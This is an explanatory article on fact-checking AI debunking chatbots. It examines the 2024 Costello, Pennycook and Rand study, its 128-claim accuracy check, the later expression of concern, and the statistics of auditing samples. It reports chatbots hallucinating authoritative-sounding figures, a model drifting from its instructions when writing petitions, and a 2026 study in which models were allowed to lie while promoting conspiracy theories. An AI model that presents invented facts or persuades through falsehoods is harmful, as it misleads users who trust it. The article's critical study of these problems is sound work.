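# Fact-checking the claims of AI debunking chatbots

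## Debunking chatbots and why their accuracy needs checking

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret work of powerful people. A few have turned out to be true, but many popular ones go against the evidence, and the people who believe them have a reputation for being impossible to persuade. Psychologists long explained this by saying that the beliefs meet a need to feel in control, certain or unusual, which facts don't meet. Attempts to correct the beliefs mostly had small effects, which seemed to support this explanation.

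Debunking chatbots are a newer approach. Researchers instruct a large language model (a program that learns from a vast body of text how to write text of its own) to argue against a conspiracy theory that a person has just described, and the conversation that follows is called a debunking dialogue. In the best-known experiments, published in 2024 as *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a few minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo lowered people's belief in theories they had held with some conviction. The three psychologists suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were generic. Committed believers often know many details that a sceptical friend has never heard of, and two believers in the same plot may rely on different ones. A language model can reply to nearly all of these details, but its replies could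 lower belief whether or not they are true.

### One dialogue from start to finish

The participants were Americans who take online surveys for pay. Each first described a conspiracy theory they found credible and then, on a second page, the evidence or events that had led them to it. One wrote that there had been a plot to kill President Kennedy, that more than one person may have fired, and that Lyndon Johnson may have ordered the killing. This participant had read articles and books on the subject but could not remember which.

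GPT-4 Turbo then summarized the two answers in a single sentence, worded as an assertion and without the label "conspiracy theory". The participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). Costello and colleagues included only people who rated it 50 or higher in the analysis, and randomly assigned about 60% of them to a debunking dialogue. The rest, the control group, chatted with the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs.

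The debunking dialogue opened with the participant's own account, so the model's first reply already addressed that person's evidence. Three rounds of exchange followed, taking 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers did not limit the length of the replies, which often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists. Afterwards the participant rated the same sentence again.

Across 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories, belief fell by about 20%. The drop was 16.8 points larger than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points larger in the second. When the researchers followed up with the first experiment's participants ten days and two months later, they found no significant return towards the old belief. The paper is now under an editorial expression of concern over inconsistencies in its dataset, though its authors say a reanalysis upholds the findings, according to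 Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

The model's instructions matter more than the result for judging its accuracy. The prompt (the text that sets a model's task before the conversation begins) gave GPT-4 Turbo the goal "to very effectively persuade users" to stop believing the theory. It also told the model to build on the user's own reasoning, create a conversation in which people could reflect on their beliefs and change them, and use simple language. It did not tell the model to be accurate, cite sources, or admit doubt where the evidence was weak. The model had no web access, so every name, date and figure came from its training. But participants read that they would be talking to a neutral AI.

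Costello and colleagues conceded that they could not guarantee the accuracy of every claim the chatbot made, and hired a professional fact-checker, who rated 127 of 128 claims true. But nothing in the set-up would have stopped a false claim from reaching participants.

### How a fluent falsehood comes about

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes how probable every possible next piece is, given the text so far, then picks one and adds it. Developers train the model to compute these probabilities by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts human writing well.

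This procedure works well for famous facts. Thousands of documents give the year of the first moon landing, so the most probable continuation is also the true one. When a detail appears in few documents or none, the model still produces the kind of text that usually appears in that position, such as a likely year, a respectable institution or a percentage of about the right size. The result may be right, nearly right or invented. A false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Developers have made hallucinations rarer with further training, and a model with web search can look things up, but neither measure guarantees accuracy.

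Readers get little warning that a chatbot has hallucinated a figure. People who are unsure of a figure tend to hesitate or go vague, and listeners use that, but a chatbot's hallucinated figure appears in the same tidy paragraph as its correct ones. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) extracted statements from later debunking dialogues. One was that, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, the temperature of steel reached up to 1,000°C. The statement sounds easy to look up because it includes an agency, a material and a number. But few people in the middle of a paid survey will find the agency's reports and check, among other things, whether the figure refers to the steel or the air around it.

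Old theories are probably easier for a chatbot to handle, because decades of writing about the Kennedy assassination and the moon landings give it plenty of true material to draw on. Researchers have since tried the same method on more recent events, using Google's Gemini models with 1,514 people who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, even the investigating authorities knew very little at that stage. The chatbot acknowledged when there was too little information to draw a conclusion, which the 2024 prompt had not asked it to do.

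### What the persuasion runs on

An occasional wrong date would matter little if people changed their minds because the chatbot was patient and polite, or because they defer to computers. *Just the Facts* tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 participants in all.

In the first experiment (1,290 people, with GPT-4), Costello and colleagues ran a close copy of the original dialogue and varied it one feature at a time. The table gives the average fall in belief, in points on the 0-to-100 scale, for the versions that changed what the model wrote or how the researchers presented it.

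| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2024 dialogue | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed credibly from the first. After adjusting for pre-treatment belief, the gap was 7.17 points (95% credible interval 2.83 to 11.39), roughly two thirds of the effect. The remaining 3.8 points may overstate what persuasion without facts achieves, because this experiment had no control group, and in the second one people who chatted about an unrelated topic came out 1.4 points lower.

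The researchers' prompt barred the model from using facts, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any other strategy based on reason, though the model still had to make clear that it considered the theory false. It used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings instead, and in 91% of its first messages it encouraged participants to think of other people, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It drew on credible sources in 2% of first messages, compared with 80% in the ordinary version. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of facts, reasoning and citations. The arm was also small, at 129 people, and the comparisons that found no change could have missed differences of up to six or seven points. Trust or politeness may also contribute to the chatbot's effect.

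Still, the other evidence supports the same conclusion. Participants whose belief had fallen mostly credited facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own theory. In the second experiment, with the newer GPT-5.2, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect, so rapport built up over several turns can explain little of that effect.

Costello and colleagues take this as good news about human reasoning, because many believers update their beliefs when given relevant counterevidence. That is a fair reading, but the experiments varied whether the model offered factual arguments, not whether those arguments were true. Participants respond to what looks like counterevidence, and an invented statistic can look very convincing. It can be tailored exactly to a believer's objection, while the available true facts may fit it badly. The 2024 paper itself raised the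 possibility that hallucinations or lies might make arguments more compelling, so that a model with looser safeguards could out-persuade a more careful one.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers recruited 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed the models to argue either against it or for it (the promoting condition), with permission to lie. Belief moved substantially in both directions, and the truth had no consistent advantage, although debunking produced more of the very large changes. The result shows that people can be persuaded by arguments that don't deserve to persuade them. However, the study tested undecided people rather than believers, and it does not show how much a stray false claim contributes to persuasion in an otherwise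 sound debunking dialogue.

Factual errors by debunking chatbots seem to matter more once the method leaves the laboratory. In a single conversation, a person who gives up a false belief about the moon landing may be better off even if one of the supporting details was wrong. But MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) reports that Costello, Pennycook and Rand have proposed building such dialogues into search engines. At that scale, a recurring error becomes a new piece of misinformation from a reassuring source. Errors also give believers an argument. Someone who already suspects a cover-up and catches an official-sounding chatbot inventing a document will probably draw a false conclusion from the chatbot's real mistake.

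### What an audit can answer

Auditing a debunking chatbot means sampling its conversations and checking what the model wrote. The question "Is it accurate?" can mean several things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

In its narrowest sense, accuracy applies to single claims. A claim is one statement of fact that a checker can take out of the conversation and test by itself, like the sentence about the steel. Claim-level accuracy is the share of claims that the checkers rate as true, or the average of their ratings. It is the easiest kind to measure, and the 127 out of 128 figure is an example. The ordinary dialogues in *Just the Facts* held about 26 claims each, so even if only one claim in a hundred were false, nearly a quarter of conversations would contain at least one false claim, assuming the errors were independent.

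Argument-level accuracy means whether the conclusion that the claims together support is true. Accurate claims could support a false conclusion because the 2024 prompt told the model to argue against whatever theory the participant named, and occasionally the theory was true. In the second experiment, 1.2% of participants named something that had really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of experiments on human subjects. A model could correctly say that many of the records are gone and that some popular stories about the programme are exaggerated, and so leave a reader doubting a documented fact. A checker who went through that conversation claim by claim would find nothing to mark as false. Belief in the true conspiracies rose by an estimated 6.5 points in the experiment, but the confidence interval, from −39 to +52, is too wide to show whether the conversations raised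 or lowered it.

An audit of past conversations does not establish whether users can rely on a chatbot next time, because it covers one model, under one prompt, on the topics that people happened to raise, and all of these change. The studies described so far span several generations of models from two companies, and whoever runs a chatbot can rewrite its prompt in a minute without users seeing any difference. Users may not adjust their trust to match these changes. In a small supplementary sample of 101 people, Costello and colleagues found that trust in AI rose by 0.8 points after one debunking dialogue, on what appears to be a seven-point scale, but there was no control group, so the figure is only suggestive. Trust also seems to make people somewhat easier to persuade. In data pooled from three experiments, each extra point of trust was associated with a further 2.1 points of belief reduction.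 A person who has had one accurate conversation may therefore bring more trust to the next one, even though it could run on a different model with different instructions.

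## The 2024 fact-check of GPT-4 Turbo's claims

The best-known figure for the accuracy of a debunking chatbot comes from two sentences in the 2024 paper by Costello and colleagues. They hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo had made in "representative example conversations" from each of 11 major groups of conspiracy theories. The fact-checker rated 127 claims (99.2%) as true, one (0.8%) as misleading and none as false, and found no liberal or conservative slant in any claim.

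This is decent evidence that the chatbot was not making up facts on a large scale, even though it was arguing from memory about topics that participants had chosen. If a fifth of GPT-4 Turbo's claims had been false, a competent checker would have found about 25 false claims in a set of this size. It is harder to tell whether the 99.2% figure holds for the other conversations, because that depends on details that Costello and colleagues mostly left out of the paper.

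### Which conversations the fact-checker saw

To group the theories, the researchers converted the one-sentence summary of each participant's theory into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ran an algorithm that groups summaries with similar numbers. It produced 14 groups, the largest about the Kennedy assassination (310 people) and the smallest about government surveillance (15 people).

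The paper's supplement describes the 12 of these groups that each made up more than 1% of the sample, including those about the moon landings, COVID-19, the September 11 attacks, the 2020 election and the death of Princess Diana. The fact-check covered 11 of them, and Costello and colleagues do not explain which one they dropped or why. If they dropped the smallest, it was a group labelled "Highly Polarized", in which participants accused Republicans or Democrats of plots such as using schools to push children to the left. Political bias would probably have shown up there first, so leaving that group out would slightly weaken the finding of no bias.

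A larger gap is that a fact-check of the major groups leaves out the 29% of theories that fitted into no group. Some of these may have been unusual versions of familiar stories, but others were presumably obscure. The fact-checker therefore mostly checked claims about well-documented topics, where hallucinations are less likely.

It is also unclear how the researchers picked conversations within each group. A random draw would have given every conversation a chance of being checked, including those that went badly. Someone choosing typical examples would tend to pass over participants who brought up an obscure document or kept asking for sources, and a model is most likely to invent something in those exchanges. The supplement prints one "representative" statement of belief for each group, including the Kennedy account quoted in the previous section. The fact-checker may have received the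 conversations that followed these statements, but nothing in the paper confirms this. The authors also do not report which version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote the checked replies, although they used one release in the first experiment and a later one in the second.

Even the number of conversations is missing. "From each" could mean one conversation per group or several. If it was one, the fact-checker read 11 of roughly 1,300 debunking dialogues, and the single misleading claim means that one conversation in eleven contained a flaw. That sounds rather different from one claim in 128, though both would describe the same result. (Even with a perfectly random draw of claims, a sample of 128 would leave room for an error rate of about 4%.)

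### Who decided what counted as a claim

If the fact-checker read 11 conversations, they averaged just under 12 claims each, and if there were more conversations, the average was lower. *Just the Facts* later found about 26 claims per conversation in a close copy of the same dialogue. So whoever divided the 2024 conversations into claims probably used larger units or left some claims out, despite the word "all".

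The replies were long enough to hold more claims. Justin Dollman's *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) found that most messages from DebunkBot, the version of the chatbot that the researchers opened to the public, ran to more than 400 words. At 400 words each, three replies come to 1,200 words, so 12 claims would be about one per hundred words.

The way text is divided into claims affects the score. Suppose a sentence contains four correct details and one wrong date. A checker could count it as one true claim with a minor error, as one misleading claim, or as four true claims and one false one. Costello and colleagues do not report how the text was divided, or whether they, the fact-checker or a language model did it. If the researchers listed the claims, they also decided what to leave out of the fact-check.

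Another problem is that a chatbot can score very well by making few claims that could turn out wrong. A general remark, for instance that large secret operations are difficult to keep quiet, is easy to rate as true and counts as much towards the total as an exact temperature or date. Dollman found the chatbot "a little evasive" when he pressed it for specifics about the origin of COVID-19, and he thought this might be because its replies were so long and general. This was only one conversation, and the public site had moved some visitors to a newer model, so it proves little about the experiments.

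### What a "true" rating required

The paper describes no instructions to the fact-checker and no standard of evidence. For the statement about the temperature of steel in the previous section, one checker might confirm that the agency it cites investigated the towers and that news reports mention similar temperatures, and rate the claim true. Another might find the figure in the agency's report and check what it refers to. The second check is slower but much more likely to catch a number attached to the wrong thing, a common kind of hallucination that is easy to miss.

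The fact-checker rated all 128 claims true, misleading or false, which is surprising because chatbots often make claims like "many experts have examined this" that a checker may be unable to confirm or refute in reasonable time. Either GPT-4 Turbo made no such claims in these conversations, someone removed them before the fact-check, or the fact-checker rated them true without confirming them. The first would count in the chatbot's favour, and either of the others would mean that the 99.2% is somewhat too high.

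Costello and colleagues mention no second rater, so readers can't tell whether another professional would have agreed. They also do not report mixing in claims that they knew to be false. Someone who reads more than a hundred plausible statements and finds nearly all of them correct may start to skim. A few planted errors would have been easy to add and would have shown whether the fact-checker was still catching them. It is also unclear whether the fact-checker knew that the claims came from a chatbot or what the researchers hoped to find.

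The paper doesn't print the one misleading claim, which would probably be the most useful item in the fact-check. It could have been a slightly rounded figure, or it could have been the main argument against a participant's theory, worded so that a true fact gave a false impression. These would need different fixes, and only the second would raise doubts about why that participant's belief fell.

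The finding of no political bias applies only to individual claims. Rating claims separately can reveal loaded wording, but not bias in which facts a chatbot arguing about the 2020 election mentions or leaves out.

The supplement, about fifty pages long, includes the chatbot's prompts, the groups of theories and the statistical models, but doesn't mention the fact-check. The paper also directs readers to a repository on the Open Science Framework, a research-sharing site, for data, code and study materials, but doesn't list the fact-checker's ratings among them. The authors put all the conversations in an online viewer, so an outsider could carry out a new audit of the 2024 dialogues. Repeating the original audit would require knowing which conversations it covered.

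### A better-documented check in the same paper

Costello and colleagues described the fact-check in little detail, but they documented a different check on GPT-4 Turbo's writing much more fully. In part of the second experiment, they asked the model to write a petition opposing each participant's conspiracy theory, then asked the participant whether they would sign it. When the researchers read the petitions, they noticed that many did not oppose the theory. For example, one participant believed that the government was hiding aliens, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a petition calling for more government transparency about aliens.

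To find out how common this was, the researchers briefly trained 670 online workers and had each rate three petitions. Of the 404 petitions that at least two people rated, a majority of raters judged only 199 (49.3%) to be against the theory. The raters were unanimous about 118 (29.2%). Costello and colleagues then dropped the petitions from their analysis and explained why.

The paper gives the number of raters, how many petitions each one read, the labels they used and how often they agreed, so a reader can assess this check. It also caught a kind of failure that the fact-check would have missed, since every sentence in a petition for transparency about aliens could be accurate. The petitions show that, in the same experiment as the dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo could write fluent text that worked against its instructions, and the researchers found this out only by reading it. This isn't evidence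 that half of the dialogues failed in the same way, because the model wrote the petitions for a different purpose and belief did fall after the dialogues.

### The 2.5% benchmark

To support the fact-check, Costello and colleagues also cited a hallucination leaderboard from the company Vectara. They reported that only 2.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims there were hallucinations. But the leaderboard tests how well models summarize a text they are given.

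A model summarizing an article can find every fact it needs in the text, but in the debunking dialogues GPT-4 Turbo had to recall facts from its training. A low error rate in summarization therefore gives little reason to expect a low error rate in debunking.

The two tasks also treat errors differently. In a summary, a hallucination is a statement that the supplied text does not support. A model that faithfully summarizes an article full of mistakes therefore makes no hallucinations, even though its summary is wrong, and a model that adds a correct date from memory may lose marks. The leaderboard measures fidelity to a source and not whether claims are true, which is what participants in a debunking dialogue need to know.

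Even if the 2.5% rate did carry over, it would still imply about three hallucinations among the fact-checker's 128 claims. By the same arithmetic as in the previous section, nearly half of all conversations would contain at least one.

Costello and colleagues took the two figures together as reason to believe that the chatbot's information was "largely accurate", and after the experiments they told participants about the limitations of generative AI. They wrote that it was unknown whether other models would be as accurate or as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo. In their 2026 study of models that argue both for and against conspiracy theories, they wrote that attempts to measure accuracy in such experiments had found little evidence of hallucinations. They also quoted a review which concluded that fears of ChatGPT as a "bullshit generator" had not come true, "at least when discussing high-profile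 and heavily discussed scientific issues". A similar qualification applies to the 2024 fact-check, which covered only popular theories.

### How the press reported the figure

The press release was the first account to drop some of the careful wording. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which publishes *Science*, reported that a professional fact-checker had evaluated "the claims made by GPT-4 Turbo" and rated 99.2% of them true. The release, reproduced in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION: Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2024), doesn't mention that there were 128 claims or that they came from selected conversations. A journalist who read only the release could reasonably have thought that the fact-checker had checked the claims from the whole experiment.

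New Zealand's Science Media Centre told journalists that the fact-check covered a sample, but it described this as a sample of the AI's "arguments" and said that 99% of them were true. The fact-checker had rated claims, and nobody had measured the accuracy of the arguments.

Popular Science's *How an AI 'debunkbot' can change a conspiracy theorist's mind* (2024) was more careful. It gave the number of claims and pointed out that the fact-checker had not read all of the chatbot's thousands of responses. But it described the 128 claims as coming from "a representative sample of the conversations", while the paper's phrase was "representative example conversations". Researchers can use a representative sample to estimate an error rate for the whole experiment, whereas a representative example is only a case that somebody considers typical.

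Popular Science also reported that when participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the chatbot confirmed their belief and gave them more evidence. The claim may have come from the researchers' press briefing. The paper reports only changes in belief for these participants, and doesn't report any check of what the chatbot wrote to them.

In the same article, Pennycook responded to the worry about errors. He conceded that some of the evidence might not be high quality, but said that "overall it's better to get the information than to not". He is probably right in the case of someone who believes that the moon landings were faked. Whether he is right in general depends on how often errors occur and how serious they are, which a fact-check of a few chosen conversations on popular theories cannot show.

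The outside experts whose comments Scimex published alongside the release did not discuss the fact-check. John Kerr, a public health researcher at the University of Otago, mainly worried that the same method could convince people of conspiracy theories, and he noted that language models can produce convincing but "utterly false" health information. His colleague Ana Stojanov was not surprised that the method worked and said AI can act like an "all-knowing other". Users who see a chatbot that way have little reason to check what it tells them, which makes an overstated accuracy figure more harmful.

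### The expression of concern and the correction

*Science* attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper on 11 June 2026. That date comes from the link to Retraction Watch's same-day report in Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026). Journals use such notices to warn readers about a possible problem while they investigate it.

Meagan Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* contains the text of the notice. The authors had learned of reporting inconsistencies, and of problems in the public dataset that made some of the paper's values difficult to reproduce. They investigated and found that the manuscript and the analysis code had applied the screening criteria differently, so the people analyzed were not exactly those the paper described. They also found that a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset.

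The author's manuscript contains a similar mismatch. It reports 774 participants in the first experiment's analysis and 1,553 in the second's, a total of 2,327, but the abstract reports 2,190. The notice does not list the affected values, so it is unclear whether this is one of them.

The authors reported the problems to *Science* in May 2026 and sent it their raw data, a corrected analysis and updated results. They said the updated results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that he was grateful for the chance to correct the record and that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

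On 29 September 2026, the authors corrected the data by adding a new version to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The average fall in belief is still about 20%, and the authors still report that it lasted two months. The archive also points to a fuller package with a detailed list of corrections and replacement supplementary materials for the article.

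None of this directly affects the fact-check. The notice does not mention it, and the 39 files in the corrected archive include no claims or ratings from the fact-checker. The errors concerned which participants belonged in the analysis, not whether the chatbot's claims were true. The one indirect connection is that the corrected archive has a new file assigning participants to groups of theories, and the fact-checker's conversations came from those groups. Some of those conversations may belong to people whom the corrected screening excludes. The ratings would still be valid, but the conversations would represent the corrected sample slightly less well.

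Shortly after the paper's publication, a user of PubPeer, a site where researchers comment on published work, wrote that it made claims "with little information on how to assess their credibility". Other users replied that the article addressed many of that user's questions. Phelan, communications director of the *Science* journals, told Retraction Watch that the later notice had nothing to do with the comment.

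The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. This supports the finding that the dialogues lower belief, but it does not recheck the 128 claims. Nyhan also argued that journals should rerun a paper's full analysis from its data and code before accepting it. A rerun might have caught the spliced rows in 2024. To check the figure of 127 out of 128 as well, the journal would have needed the list of claims, the ratings and the sources behind them.

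## Choosing which conversations to check, and how many

An audit's result applies only to the conversations that the auditors could have picked, so they need to define that list first. For the 2024 experiments, the obvious list is the roughly 1,300 debunking dialogues in the main analysis, which excluded several groups of people. Costello and colleagues turned away anyone who wrote incoherently in a short test answer or failed an attention check and, in the second experiment, anyone using a mobile phone. They also left out of the analysis people who said that GPT-4 Turbo had summarized their theory wrongly.

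A model that has wrongly summarized a participant's theory may rebut claims the participant never made. The first experiment had 55 participants whose theories were wrongly summarized. The researchers' online viewer includes conversations with excluded participants, so an auditor could add them. Someone checking the experiment would probably leave them out, but anyone deciding whether to offer the chatbot to the public needs them, along with the phone users and the people who write badly, because a public website will attract all of them.

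### Drawing the sample

Once the list is settled, the safest method is to number the conversations and have a computer draw from them at random. Hand-picking "representative" examples, as in the 2024 fact-check, can miss errors that are concentrated in unusual conversations. Suppose that one participant in ten presses the chatbot for documents, that a fifth of its claims to these people are false, and that its other conversations contain no false claims. The overall false rate is 2%, but an auditor who picks only typical conversations will skip that tenth and find no errors, however many claims they check.

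A random draw can still miss small topics by chance. In the second 2024 experiment, 1.2% of participants wrote about the death of Princess Diana, and a random sample of 50 conversations would include none of them more than half the time. To prevent this, auditors can divide the list into groups (strata) and draw at random within each one. Theories that fit no topic need their own stratum. They made up 29% of the 2024 sample and about 47% in the 2026 study, where Costello and colleagues sorted theories into 18 topics.

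Auditors can also oversample a stratum, taking more conversations from it than its size would justify. This makes sense where errors are likely but conversations are few, as with obscure theories and very recent events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) raises the possibility that a chatbot without clear counterevidence reduces belief by pointing out how little supports the theory. Checkers would then need to judge claims about what nobody knows yet, and record the date of each judgment.

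Oversampling late turns is also worthwhile. In *HalluHard* (2026), a test of hallucination over several turns, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on for research questions and medical guidelines, but fell for coding. In *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), 12 of 13 models scored lower on factual recall in multi-turn conversations than in single answers, and the drop was statistically significant for nine. There was weaker evidence that they also hallucinated more, since the rise was significant for only three. Neither benchmark tested debunking, but both give a reason to check more than the opening replies. The 2024 dialogues all had three rounds, so late replies are easy to find. In the 2026 study, participants could stop after their second message or send up to ten, and they averaged four or five. A random sample of claims would therefore include few from the longest conversations, all from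 people who chose to keep going.

Hostile users are harder to sample. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that assistants hallucinated more with people than with simulated users, apparently because people asked for very specific things, such as web addresses. Part of the gap may come from the method, since the human users flagged errors in their own conversations while outside annotators checked the simulated ones. But a believer trying to catch a chatbot in an error will probably ask for even more specific things, such as page numbers and witnesses' names, and paid survey participants have little reason to do that. Auditors may have to recruit people to act as hostile users, and should report those conversations separately because nobody knows what share of real users they represent.

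If auditors sample some groups more heavily than others but know each group's share of all conversations, they can correct the overall error rate by weighting. Suppose they check 150 conversations about recognized topics and 150 about unclassified theories, and find that 1% of claims are false in the first group and 5% in the second. The simple average of 3% is too high, because unclassified theories made up only 29% of the 2024 sample. Multiplying each rate by its group's share (0.71 × 1% + 0.29 × 5%) gives about 2.2%, if conversations in both groups contain similar numbers of claims. The auditors also get a more precise estimate for unclassified theories than they would from a simple random sample of 300 conversations, which would include only about 87 on those theories.

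Automated checkers remove some of these choices. In their 2026 study, Costello and colleagues had a language model check every conversation in the first three experiments, 95,707 claims in total. People cannot read that much, so human checks of the machine's work still require sampling. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers extracted 466,769 claims from their chatbots' messages and gave two professional fact-checkers a stratified sample of 198 messages.

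### What a clean result can rule out

The fact-checker rated none of the 128 claims in Costello and colleagues' 2024 sample false. Suppose the researchers had drawn those claims independently and at random. If a share p of all the chatbot's claims is false, the chance of finding no false claims among n is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a false rate of 1%, a sample of 128 would contain no false claims 28% of the time. With a false rate of 2.3%, this would happen only 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with any false rate from zero up to about 2.3%, or one in 43, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound.

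The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. A stricter auditor can replace the 0.05 with a smaller number, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains for clinical trials. Using 0.01, for 99% confidence, raises the bound for 128 clean claims to 3.5%.

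Counting the one misleading claim as a problem gives a two-sided 95% interval from 0.02% to 4.3%. The textbook error bar, 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from −0.7% to 2.3%. A negative error rate is impossible, and the upper end is about half what it should be. With no errors, the textbook bar has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the chatbot is never misleading. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed in simulations that such bars are often too narrow for small samples. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one over the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which tends to be too wide. Here, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson both put the upper limit at 4.3%.

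The same arithmetic gives the sample size for a new audit. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of claims are false, an auditor needs to check 299 independent claims and find none false. If the plan allows for one false claim, the number rises to 473. The auditor should set the number in advance, because adding claims until the result looks good raises the chance of passing a chatbot that makes too many false claims.

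These bounds also depend on the checker noticing every false claim. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that when a trial reports no side effects, readers ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If a fact-checker catches only four out of five false claims, the bound of 2.3% rises to 2.9%.

### Why 128 claims may count as 62

The calculations so far treat each claim as independent evidence, but claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together. If GPT-4 Turbo gets an investigation's findings wrong in its first reply, it may well build on the mistake in its second. An easy topic makes every claim in the conversation more likely to be true. Twelve claims from one conversation therefore reveal less about the chatbot than one claim from each of twelve conversations.

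Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, for which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives Leslie Kish's formula:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of claims per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same conversation. If ρ is 0, knowing that one claim is false doesn't help predict whether the others are. If ρ is 1, the claims in each conversation are either all true or all false. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the effective sample, which is the number of independent claims that would be equally informative.

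Suppose the 2024 fact-check covered 11 conversations, one for each topic, averaging 11.6 claims each. If the correlation between claims in the same conversation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 10.6, or about 2.1. The effective sample falls to about 62 claims, and the upper bound on the error rate when no errors are found rises from 2.3% to 4.7%. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

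| Correlation within a conversation | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper bound with no false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 128 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 62 | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | 31 | 9.3% |
| 1 | 11.6 | 11 | 24% |

The value of 0.1 is an assumption that the fact-check can't test, because it found only one flawed claim, far too few to show whether errors cluster. Evidence from other tests suggests that the value isn't especially pessimistic. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for clustering on three benchmarks with groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. The standard errors that allowed for clustering were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large, which gives design effects (the squares of these ratios) of about 1.2, 3.5 and 9.3. Miller advises researchers to report the number of clusters as well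 as the number of questions. For the 2024 fact-check, the clusters would be conversations.

In a larger audit, auditors can estimate the effect of clustering from their own data. One method is to redraw whole conversations at random many times and see how much the error rate varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates this. The method needs a fair number of conversations. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the standard corrections, and Bowyer and colleagues found that even corrected error bars were unreliable in small samples.

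Clustering also affects how auditors should spend their time. At a correlation of 0.1, auditors who check 11.6 claims per conversation would need about 617 clean claims from 53 conversations to show a false rate below 1%. If they drew two claims at random from each conversation, they would need only about 330 claims, but from 165 conversations. Each claim is more informative when the claims are spread across more conversations, but a checker who reads a whole conversation has to learn the topic only once and can notice when one reply contradicts another. A sensible compromise would be to estimate the error rate from a few random claims in each of many conversations, and read a smaller number of conversations in full.

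No formula can correct for conversations that weren't chosen at random. The design effect accounts for similarity between the claims in the sample, but not for conversations that somebody passed over. The limits of 2.3%, 4.3% and 4.7% for the 2024 fact-check would therefore apply if its conversations had been drawn at random, but the true limits are unknown.

### From claims to conversations

In the first three experiments of the 2026 study, each conversation held about 12.5 claims concrete enough to check. If 2.3% of claims were false, the chance that all 12.5 were true would be 0.977^12.5, or about 75%, so about one conversation in four would hold at least one false claim.

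This assumes that errors are independent. If they cluster, fewer conversations contain an error, but those conversations contain more of them. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clusters by giving each one its own success rate. Under the same model, with a correlation of 0.1, about one in six conversations would be flawed. The person in a flawed conversation is then more likely to get several false claims that appear to support one another.

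Auditors can avoid the conversion by counting the conversations that contain at least one false claim. This requires no assumption about how claims within a conversation are related, but it reduces the sample size to the number of conversations. If the 2024 fact-check covered 11 conversations and one had a flaw, the 95% interval for the share of flawed conversations runs from 0.2% to 41%. Showing that fewer than 1% of conversations contain a false claim would take 299 conversations without one, or about 3,700 claims. That is a lot of work for human fact-checkers, though far less than the automated checker did in 2026.

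### What an average can hide

A chatbot with a low overall error rate can still have a very high one on a particular topic. Suppose that 2% of conversations concern one recent event, and that 20% of the chatbot's claims about it are false, compared with 0.5% of its claims about everything else. The overall rate is 0.9%, which would pass a 1% standard. *HalluHard* reports real differences of this kind. GPT-5's hallucination rate on coding questions was 28.7% for Python and 62.0% for Elixir, a much less common programming language.

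The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug side effects. The 2024 fact-check averaged about 12 claims per topic, which is too few for the shortcut, but the exact formula puts the upper bound at 22%. The fact-check is therefore weak evidence about any single topic. Auditors who want to vouch for each topic at the 1% level need 299 independent claims per topic. If they test a dozen topics separately at the usual 5% level without correcting for the number of tests, they also have a 46% chance of falsely flagging at least one as worse than the rest.

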